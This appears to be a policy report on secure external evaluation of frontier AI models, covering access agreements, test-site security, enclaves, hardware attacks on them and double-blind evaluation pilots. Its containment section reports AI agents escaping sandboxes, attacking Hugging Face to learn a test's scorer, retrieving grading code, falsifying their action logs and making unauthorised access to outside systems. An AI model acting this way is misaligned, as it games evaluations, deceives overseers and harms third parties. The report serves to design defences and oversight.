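Developers' control over evaluators' reports loosened during 2026. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says Anthropic made no cuts. Under terms announced in October, Anthropic gave up the veto but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

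Even without a veto, a developer can remove much of the evidence. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

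The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then asked Anthropic about the cuts. Pip White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A government evaluator would face the same problem if it had to persuade a parliament of its findings. The evaluator's access agreement could avoid this by letting a few legislators or their cleared staff read the full version.

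Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company independently of its management. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One such model took part in the July hacking incident, so the public might learn nothing from Transluce about the kind of model that most needs scrutiny.

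Apollo has agreed to an unusual rule that it cannot publish what OpenAI's employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks, and Apollo can still use a remark to decide where to look. But Apollo may be unable to report a true statement if it finds no documents to support it.

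OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay lets a developer fix a fault before criminals learn about it, but an open-ended one could keep a damaging finding secret until after a model's release. The limit of 30 business days suggested for access agreements would prevent this if the evaluator could warn officials in the meantime.

Evaluators may also soften their own reports. METR acknowledged that while drafting its report on the OpenAI incident, it was aware that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate. It said this affected some of its judgments about drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

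### The operating routine

Hurel and colleagues base their proposed controls for outside evaluators on established security principles, including giving people the least access their work requires, ending that access on a fixed date, collecting as little data as possible, and assuming that an intruder has already got in. They make the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each control. A government team could apply the same principles to its own visits.

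Everyone is vetted before they enter. A government security clearance may show that a person is unlikely to leak secrets, but the developer will also want to know whether they recently worked for a competitor. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer could use this kind of power to keep out its best-informed critics, so it should have to give a written reason for each rejection.

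Inside the site, the team should divide the work so that few people see more than one secret. The person who writes questions about weapons does not need to open the training code, and the developer's technician can repair a server without reading the questions. Two people, one from the government and one from the developer, should approve every file that leaves, so that a thief would have to corrupt both to get a file released.

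Logs let both sides check who did what, but a complete log of the evaluator's commands would give the developer the test questions. Keeping two records can solve this. The developer keeps one that lists who connected, which of its files they opened and how much data left the sandbox. The other is sealed and contains the prompts and replies. The neutral expert who handles disputes can open it if the developer suspects a breach.

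Passwords and access keys should expire at the end of each working day and work only on the site's own machines. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could do far more damage.

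If something goes wrong, each side needto tell the other within hours, whether a developer discovers it has recorded the test questions or an evaluator loses a laptop. Outsiders whom the model has affected should also be told. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

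When testing ends, the team has to destroy altered models and saved activations, including any backups. Encrypting the disks at the start makes this easier, because destroying the encryption key makes every copy unreadable at once. Someone from each side should watch the destruction. The same day, the developer cancels the visitors' building passes and closes their accounts, shared message channels and any accounts they created for automated tools. It should then try the old logins to confirm that they no longer work.

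### When the tested model leaves the test

All these controls restrain people, but in 2026 the most serious failures at test sites involved the models. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents. It meant to isolate them from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had started communicating on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

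METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of faults in the test, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

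OpenAI reported another incident on 19 July. Five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). METR's investigation did not cover this incident.

Evaluators normally keep their grading code secret, so this containment failure was also a breach of secrecy, although no person had been dishonest. Agents that could reach the grading code might also have reached other files on the same network.

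Anthropic found similar failures when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In these tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

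Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed that set only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An escape can therefore go unnoticed for months, even at a company that keeps good records and has strong reasons to look for one.

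Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described continuing but milder failures, in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Government evaluators can make the same kind of mistake, as the UK institute did when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access.

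OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and continually tests the containment with its strongest models. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These changes are sensible, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

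Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for letting evaluators study a developer's internal use of AI. Doing so also means they will handle less finished models, which may behave less predictably than the product.

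A sandbox for testing agents should therefore keep the weights and the agent's tools on different machines. One holds the weights and computes the model's replies. The other, which contains no secrets, carries out the commands in those replies. Only text should pass between the two, so an agent that takes over the second machine still has no direct route to the weights file. Each agent needs its own tool machine, and the scorer should run where no agent can reach it.

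The logs need similar protection. METR recommends treating the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure. If the machine that holds the weights records each reply before sending it to the tool machine, an agent on the tool machine cannot rewrite that record. The evaluator can then compare the record with the tool machine's log and look for commands that appear in only one.

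The choice of site determines what a model can damage if these barriers fail. An agent that escapes at the developer's offices is close to the company's research computers, while one that escapes at a government facility may be close to official networks. At either site, the sandbox should not share a package server, storage or login system with the rest of the building.

### Acceptance checks

Both sides can rehearse the whole evaluation with dummy weights to find many faults before the real weights arrive. An openly available model of similar size works well, because evaluators can compare its scores inside the sandbox with its scores elsewhere. The developer should add a hidden marker to the dummy file so that it can recognise any piece that leaks. The rehearsal should cover every stage, from delivering the file to destroying it.

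| What to check | What the team does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Runs the full test on an open model, inside the sandbox and outside | The two sets of scores agree within normal variation |
| Theft | Hires specialists to try to remove the dummy weights, using an evaluator's login | No piece of the marked file leaves |
| Connections | Tries to reach the internet and the building's network from every machine | Every attempt fails and sets off an alarm |
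| Secrecy of the tests | Asks the developer's engineers to find a planted question in their records | They cannot find it |
| Logs | Carries out a scripted list of actions, including attempts to alter the logs | The logs show every action on the list |
| Tasks | Completes each task by the intended method | Every task is possible |
| Stopping | Orders a halt during a busy test | All activity stops within the agreed time and the records survive |
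| Closing | Tries expired logins and attempts to recover deleted files | Neither works |

The team should repeat the connection check at the start of every test, since a later change to the network can invalidate an earlier result. This check would probably have exposed the configuration error at Anthropic's partner. The team must test the connection directly rather than rely on the settings or on statements in the model's prompt.

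The OpenAI incident suggests that checking the tasks is a safety measure as well as a matter of scientific quality, because impossible tasks led many agents to look for ways to cheat. If the evaluator does not know a solution to one of the hardest tasks, it should mark the task, watch it more closely and give the model a legitimate way to report that it cannot finish.

The theft check should measure how much data can leave in practice. If the site allows 10 megabytes of results out a day, removing a two-terabyte file through that channel would take about 548 years. A forgotten maintenance connection at one gigabit per second could transfer the same file in under five hours. The specialists should therefore look for unofficial routes, including portable drives, backups and the supplier's remote-repair tools.

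A site that passes a rehearsal may still fail to contain a more capable model than the one used in the rehearsal. To reduce this risk, the team can ask the strongest model it may safely use to try to escape, with nothing valuable inside the site and a person ready to stop the model. The team should repeat the checks after any change to the hardware, software or tasks. The agreed testing period should start only once the site has passed, so that repairs do not use up the evaluator's time with the model.

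## Building an enclave that both sides can verify

Even at a well-guarded site, the developer and the evaluator have to trust whoever runs the machines. An enclave reduces the need for that trust by encrypting its memory, so the machine's owner, administrators and operating system cannot read what is inside.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a system that should withstand an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the stored files. Each party also treats the others as possible attackers. The paper covers only running a model, so an enclave designed this way does not protect an unencrypted backup that a developer leaves on a poorly protected server.

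### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. To sign a document, a computer uses a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a processor combines the two:

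1. The manufacturer fixes secret numbers in each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key for encrypting the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware and operating system up to the program that runs the test.
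4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys for communicating with the outside. The chip signs an attestation report that contains the temporary public key and all the hashes.

The report identifies the software but does not establish that it is safe. If the enclave's operating system allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the test program after the chip had signed the report. The system therefore needs its remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and its programs must be able to send data out only by the agreed route.

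The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for these guarantees to hold. A flaw in any part of it could expose the weights or the questions, so a smaller base is easier to defend. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

### What each side checks before releasing its secrets

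The developer should check the report before releasing the weights, and the evaluator should check it separately before releasing the questions, so that neither has to rely on the other's check.

| Check | What the verifier does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | Traces the report's signature back to the manufacturer's certificate | Ordinary software posing as an enclave |
| Freshness | Sends a random number and confirms that the report contains it | Someone reusing an old report after changing the machine |
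| Expected hashes | Compares every hash with the software both sides approved | A modified test program |
| Firmware version | Rejects any version below an agreed minimum | Attacks through flaws the manufacturer has already fixed |
| Debugging | Confirms that the enclave's debug mode is off | The operator reading the enclave's memory |

The minimum firmware version that a verifier accepts needs regular review. In August 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in the firmware behind TDX, its enclave technology for servers. A verifier with a minimum set in July would have kept accepting the flawed version until someone raised the minimum.

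The developer can deliver the encrypted weights well before the test and hold back only the decryption key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave sends its attestation report to a key service. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's temporary public key, and sends it back, so that only that enclave can decrypt the weights.

A cloud company's key service is the most convenient option, but anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the rules for releasing keys and decrypt the weights elsewhere. The developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, though it then has to build the service securely. The developer should also revoke key access for any enclave program it retires. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw and use it to obtain the weights.

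Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the user verifies a genuine enclave but encrypts data to a compromised server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. This weakens the assurance that Trask and colleagues draw from putting the enclave's public key in the report.

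The risk arises because the report shows which software is running but not which server it is running on. Both sides could reduce it by recording each machine's identity at installation and accepting reports only from those machines. Intel notes that owners can use certificates during attestation to show which machines they control.

### Why both sides must be able to rebuild the software

A hash is useful only if the verifier knows what software it represents. If the developer supplies the test program and publishes its source code, the evaluator can read the code but cannot tell whether the developer added something when compiling it into the program that the enclave runs. The hash would confirm only that the enclave is running whatever the developer supplied.

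A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who builds the program from the same source code gets an identical file and hash. The evaluator can rebuild the program itself or ask someone it trusts to do so. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch. If a reproducible build is not possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, which is slower and less certain. Reproducible builds are still hard to achieve, and the first pilot with a commercial model did not have them for every layer.

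Publishing the enclave's program does not have to reveal the model's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. The developer supplies the architecture and weights as encrypted data, and the loader decrypts them inside the enclave. This works best if the model uses standard operations. A developer with its own specialised inference code would have to rewrite it or persuade the evaluator to accept code it cannot fully inspect.

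Only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's built-in instructions and the firmware of its security processor. Trask and colleagues accept this because the same company already signs the attestation reports, and because these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one customer. A government may be less comfortable with this, because AMD and Intel are both American, so a foreign evaluator testing an American model would depend on an American company to keep its questions secret.

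### Bringing the GPUs into the enclave

Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the computer's main processor. An enclave that covered only the main processor would have to send the weights to an unprotected GPU.

Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. The GPU produces its own attestation report, and software in the processor's enclave checks the report before sending any secrets. The processor then encrypts the weights and questions, and the GPU decrypts them into its private memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe attaching an ordinary GPU to the enclave and blocking all other access to the GPU. They warn that this method "is not airtight", partly because the data travels between the chips unencrypted.

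Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. Most of the delay comes from the link between the processor and the GPU, because everything that crosses it needs encrypting and decrypting. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that sending one command to Nvidia's B200 GPU took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, so the added delay lengthened a 4.5-millisecond step by about 2.3 milliseconds.

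Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it. In a simplified test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Reading a model's internals causes a larger slowdown because current tools prevent this replay.

The link also slows the loading of a model. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, against 51.6 normally. At those speeds, a two-terabyte model spread evenly over 16 GPUs, each with its own link, would take about 36 seconds to load instead of 2.4. That delay hardly matters if it happens once, but it adds up when models are loaded repeatedly. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of one GPU and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode. An evaluator comparing several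 versions of a model should therefore finish testing one before loading the next.

### The cost for ordinary inference

Trask and colleagues say confidential mode slows Nvidia's H100 GPU by less than 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give a range of 5% to 7%. This fits the result for GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran in an enclave, but another model took 11% longer.

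Independent measurements vary more. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found a slowdown of less than 9% for three models, and almost none for the largest. But the largest model produced only about 2.5 tokens (word fragments) a second on an H100 even without protection, so a small delay for each token would hardly show. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) sent models a steady stream of requests and found slowdowns of 15% and 17% relative to normal speed. The paper reports these as 18% and 21% because it calculates them as a share of the slower, confidential speed.

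| Source | Hardware | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | 8 billion weights | 7% fewer tokens a second |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | 70 billion weights, compressed | About zero |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion weights | 15% fewer tokens a second |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 billion weights | 17% fewer tokens a second |
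| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s | 744 billion weights | 7% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software | 229 billion weights | 1.5% fewer tokens a second |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 8 billion weights | 34% to 39% fewer tokens a second |

The software's configuration seems to matter more than the model's size. Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in a low figure. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services. Both pairs nonetheless published some unfavourable results.

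An evaluator using H100s could reasonably follow Wang and colleagues' advice to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity, then measure the actual slowdown during the rehearsal. With the larger of the two losses they reported, a test that needed 20 days of computing would take about 24. Fine-tuning may also slow down more than inference does in the best results, since Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed training on eight B200s by 10% to 13%.

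None of these measurements covers a model too large for one server. Asad and Grunseid used GPUs in a single machine and did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many servers as future work. Until engineers have tested such a system, the overhead of running the largest models in an enclave remains uncertain.

### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

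Enclaves could also help show that a developer sells the same model it submitted for testing, which nobody could guarantee in 2023, according to *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The institute and the company Mithril Security built a demonstration that ran a model in an enclave on Intel processors, but without GPUs it was too slow for practical use.

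An inspector could use a hash of the weights to check that the developer's commercial service runs the same model that was evaluated. During the evaluation, the enclave's program hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the signed results. The developer then runs its commercial service in enclaves that do the same. If the hashes match, the enclaves loaded the same weights, and the inspector can confirm this without seeing them.

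An attestation report cannot establish which weights the developer intends to sell, although McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors using an enclave know they are testing the correct ones. The tested weights have to be compared with the deployed weights even after release, so the developer has to accept the cost of enclaves for its commercial service as well as for the test.

Even matching hashes leave several things unproved:

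- Customers might still get another model, because the developer could run enclaves on only some of its servers. Inspectors would need to connect as ordinary customers and ask for attestation reports.
- The model might behave differently in use. Its behaviour also depends on its filters, standing instructions, tools and settings, so the developer would have to include these in the comparison.
- A different hash does not always mean a meaningful change. Developers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. An enclave could perform an agreed compression on the tested weights and sign the new hash.
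- The hash reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model or whether the model is safe.

*PAL*M* (2026) develops a broader way to attest to the properties of large models, using Intel processors and H100 GPUs. It assumes that the hardware works as intended and that nobody physically tampers with it. This assumption is weakest when a developer runs its own data centre, because the developer then has both a reason to swap the model and access to the machines.

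### Attacks on enclaves

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that whoever hosts the machine may be able to break an enclave's guarantees alone. This conflicts with Trask and colleagues' argument that breaking them would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD enclaves in current servers. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and worked out secrets from patterns in the encrypted traffic. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack can expose a key that Intel machines use in attestation. SecurityWeek reported that it also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because GPU protection relies on the processor's enclave.

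Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its enclave technology, SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on attacks of this type. A fix would require new hardware because the weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains.

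In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a more powerful attack, which uses a device with $159 of parts to make protected machines keep reading out-of-date data. An attacker needs only one brief visit to install the device, but must also control the server's software. On Intel machines, the researchers could read a protected machine's memory and make a malicious machine pass attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to alter data in an up-to-date Intel TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read it.

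The makers' position is reasonable for a customer that trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings, but less so when two parties distrust each other and one of them owns the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff, people who handle equipment in transit, and governments with legal powers among those who might get access. A developer asked to send its weights to a government facility could reasonably worry about government access.

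Attacks that need no device attached to the memory are easier to fix. In November 2026 researchers disclosed *Mior* (2026), which let a malicious host read and alter an AMD enclave's memory and forge attestation reports. The step that gave access to the memory worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD accepted that such attacks were within scope. It had issued a firmware fix in August and planned to send server makers a further update in December. A verifier should refuse affected machines until their operators have installed both.

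Updates cannot fix every failure. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from an older AMD server chip. A chip's signing key normally depends on its firmware version, which stops a machine from claiming updates it doesn't have. Someone with the root secret could presumably produce the key for any version, so the verifier's minimum version requirement would offer no protection. The safest response is to reject that chip model.

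Enclaves are still worth using because they stop many attackers who have no access to the hardware and make attacks harder for the rest. But they cannot replace a guarded building. An attacker can install a device like DDRop's in minutes, so neither side should be alone with the machines, and staff from both should inspect the memory slots, seal the servers and keep cameras on them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly makes physical security a prerequisite, does not rely on hardware keys alone, and keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility even when it is encrypted.

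### Cryptographic alternatives

Three cryptographic methods could protect an evaluation without relying on a chip maker's secrets, but all of them are far slower than an enclave.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The evaluator could encrypt its questions, the developer could run the model on questions it can't read, and only the evaluator could decrypt the answers. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secrets into random-looking pieces, and computers run by different parties, each holding only some of the pieces, calculate the result together. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights.

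| Method | Notable published result | Time | Main drawback for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | NEXUS (2024), BERT-base, 110 million weights | 37 seconds for one input | Does not prove which model the developer used |
| Multi-party computation | SIGMA (2023), Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 44 seconds for one pass through the model | Assumes that everyone follows the procedure |
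| Zero-knowledge proof | zkLLM (2024), 13 billion weights | Up to 15 minutes for one proof | The developer sees the questions |

A model usually needs one pass for each token it writes, so SIGMA would take more than an hour to produce 100 tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-weight model in an H100 enclave wrote 67 tokens a second, nearly 3,000 times SIGMA's rate, although the hardware differed. GLM-5.1, which Pour Demain ran in an enclave, is 57 times the size of the largest model in the table. Newer systems have probably narrowed these gaps, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic still judged homomorphic encryption too immature for large-scale inference.

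Zero-knowledge proofs may become useful sooner because an inspector would not need one for every answer. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights, and an inspector could later demand proofs for a random sample of the answers customers received. At zkLLM's speed, proving 100 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 25 hours. Proofs for a leading model would take much longer, but the inspector could trust them even if the developer had tampered with its own machines.

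## Running a test that neither side can see

An enclave keeps its contents hidden from the owner of the machine it runs on. To test a secret model with secret questions, a developer and an evaluator must both put material into the same enclave, so each also needs protection from the other's software. A double-blind evaluation provides this protection, so that the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

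Trask and colleagues explain the idea with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a short program that takes two bank balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, confirm that an enclave is running it, and enter their balances. In a model evaluation, the weights and the questions replace the balances. But letting both sides read the program becomes a problem, because the developer's inference code and the evaluator's scoring code may also contain secrets.

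### The procedure step by step

Since 2017 the nonprofit OpenMined has been developing PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations run calculations on each other's data without seeing it. In a double-blind evaluation, PySyft carries code, approvals and results between the two sides.

1. **Agreement.** The developer and the evaluator choose a model and a set of questions.
2. **Launch.** One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special power over it.
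3. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks the report separately.
4. **Mock versions.** Each side can supply a fake model or fake questions in the same format as the real ones, so that the other side can write and debug its code.
5. **Upload.** Each side sends its real material and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. **Approval.** Each side reads the other's code, apart from any hidden parts, and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
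7. **Execution and release.** The enclave runs the code and sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.
8. **Shutdown.** The enclave closes and erases what it held.

The two sides can skip the mock versions if the model accepts questions in a standard format. They can also approve the code before uploading anything secret, as the participants in a 2024 trial did, so that either side can reject the other's code without having exposed any secrets.

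Approval has to cover how often the code may run and what it may release, because an evaluator with unlimited runs could collect enough answers to distil the model. PySyft includes a rule that lets code run only once, and OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains how to write one that permits a fixed number of runs. PySyft has no ready-made rules for releasing only averages or limiting the amount of data, so the two sides would have to write their own.

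Reviewers need to read the code carefully. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Syft package* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, such as opening files or running commands on the server. Once someone had approved the code, the server ran it. The 2026 pilot used the later 0.10 series.

### Trusting code that the other side has hidden

A developer may want to hide part of its inference code because the code reveals how the model works. The evaluator then has to worry that the hidden part will copy the test questions and send them to the developer.

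Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of ordinary operations. A language model mostly adds and multiplies large tables of numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The arrangement of these operations may be valuable, but the operations themselves are not secret. Anyone can read the library's code and check which functions only change numbers in memory, as addition does, and which open a network connection.

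The two sides can therefore agree on a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only these operations, and the enclave attests to the result. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code calculates, but knows that the code has no direct way to send the questions out.

An evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way, but the developer needs a stricter list. The evaluator receives the results, so it could use hidden scoring code to steal part of the model by disguising weights as scores. Limiting the size of the results reduces this risk. A pass or fail mark for each of 1,000 questions takes only 125 bytes, far too little to hold a useful part of a model. Full written replies take much more space, so the developer would want to see the code that produces them.

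A list of permitted operations also cannot establish that the hidden code hasn't been rigged for the test. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic to add a second, better-behaved model that answers any question that looks dangerous. The evaluator would need to compare the tested software with the software that customers use.

### A rehearsal with public material

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial of the procedure, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for the institute's secret questions. The trial therefore tested whether two organisations could agree on a calculation and run it together, but did not protect any real secrets.

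With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest reviewing and approving.

The trial also exposed more than a real evaluation should. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that the researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture and that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. Participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure connection.

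### The 2026 pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation that used real secrets from both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions.

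AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives harmful replies. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, keeps some AILuminate prompts in reserve, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies, and had its own staff judge the replies. Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

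| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased AILuminate prompts, then Singapore's private prompts on harmful content in a local context |
| Enclave | AMD processor and Nvidia H100 GPU | Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Whose services verified the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's | Google's |
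| Published scores | None | None |

The secrets in the pilot were real, but Google did not risk its best model. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap version of Gemini. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model to 14 months before the announcement, and Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) had reported results for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March. The pilot therefore did not test a model before its release, when a developer has the most to lose.

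The technical report and the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined don't give the scores or the number of prompts. The pilot is good evidence that organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model is. Outsiders also can't tell whether hiding the prompts made a difference. To find out, AVERI could have compared the model's score on the reserve prompts with its score on similar AILuminate prompts that developers have already seen.

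### A design that publishes a signed result

An evaluator could prove which test produced a score without revealing the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that signs a record linking hashes of the model, test code and questions to one overall score. The enclave then publishes the record in a public log, so customers who use the model through an enclave can check the model's score.

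Their design also differs in running the model and the test code in an inner sandbox within the enclave, so that malicious code in either cannot tamper with the enclave's own software. This limits the damage hidden code can do even if a reviewer misses it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave, Amazon's Nitro, had no GPU, which made the test slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. A GPU enclave like the one in Google's pilot would remove most of that disadvantage.

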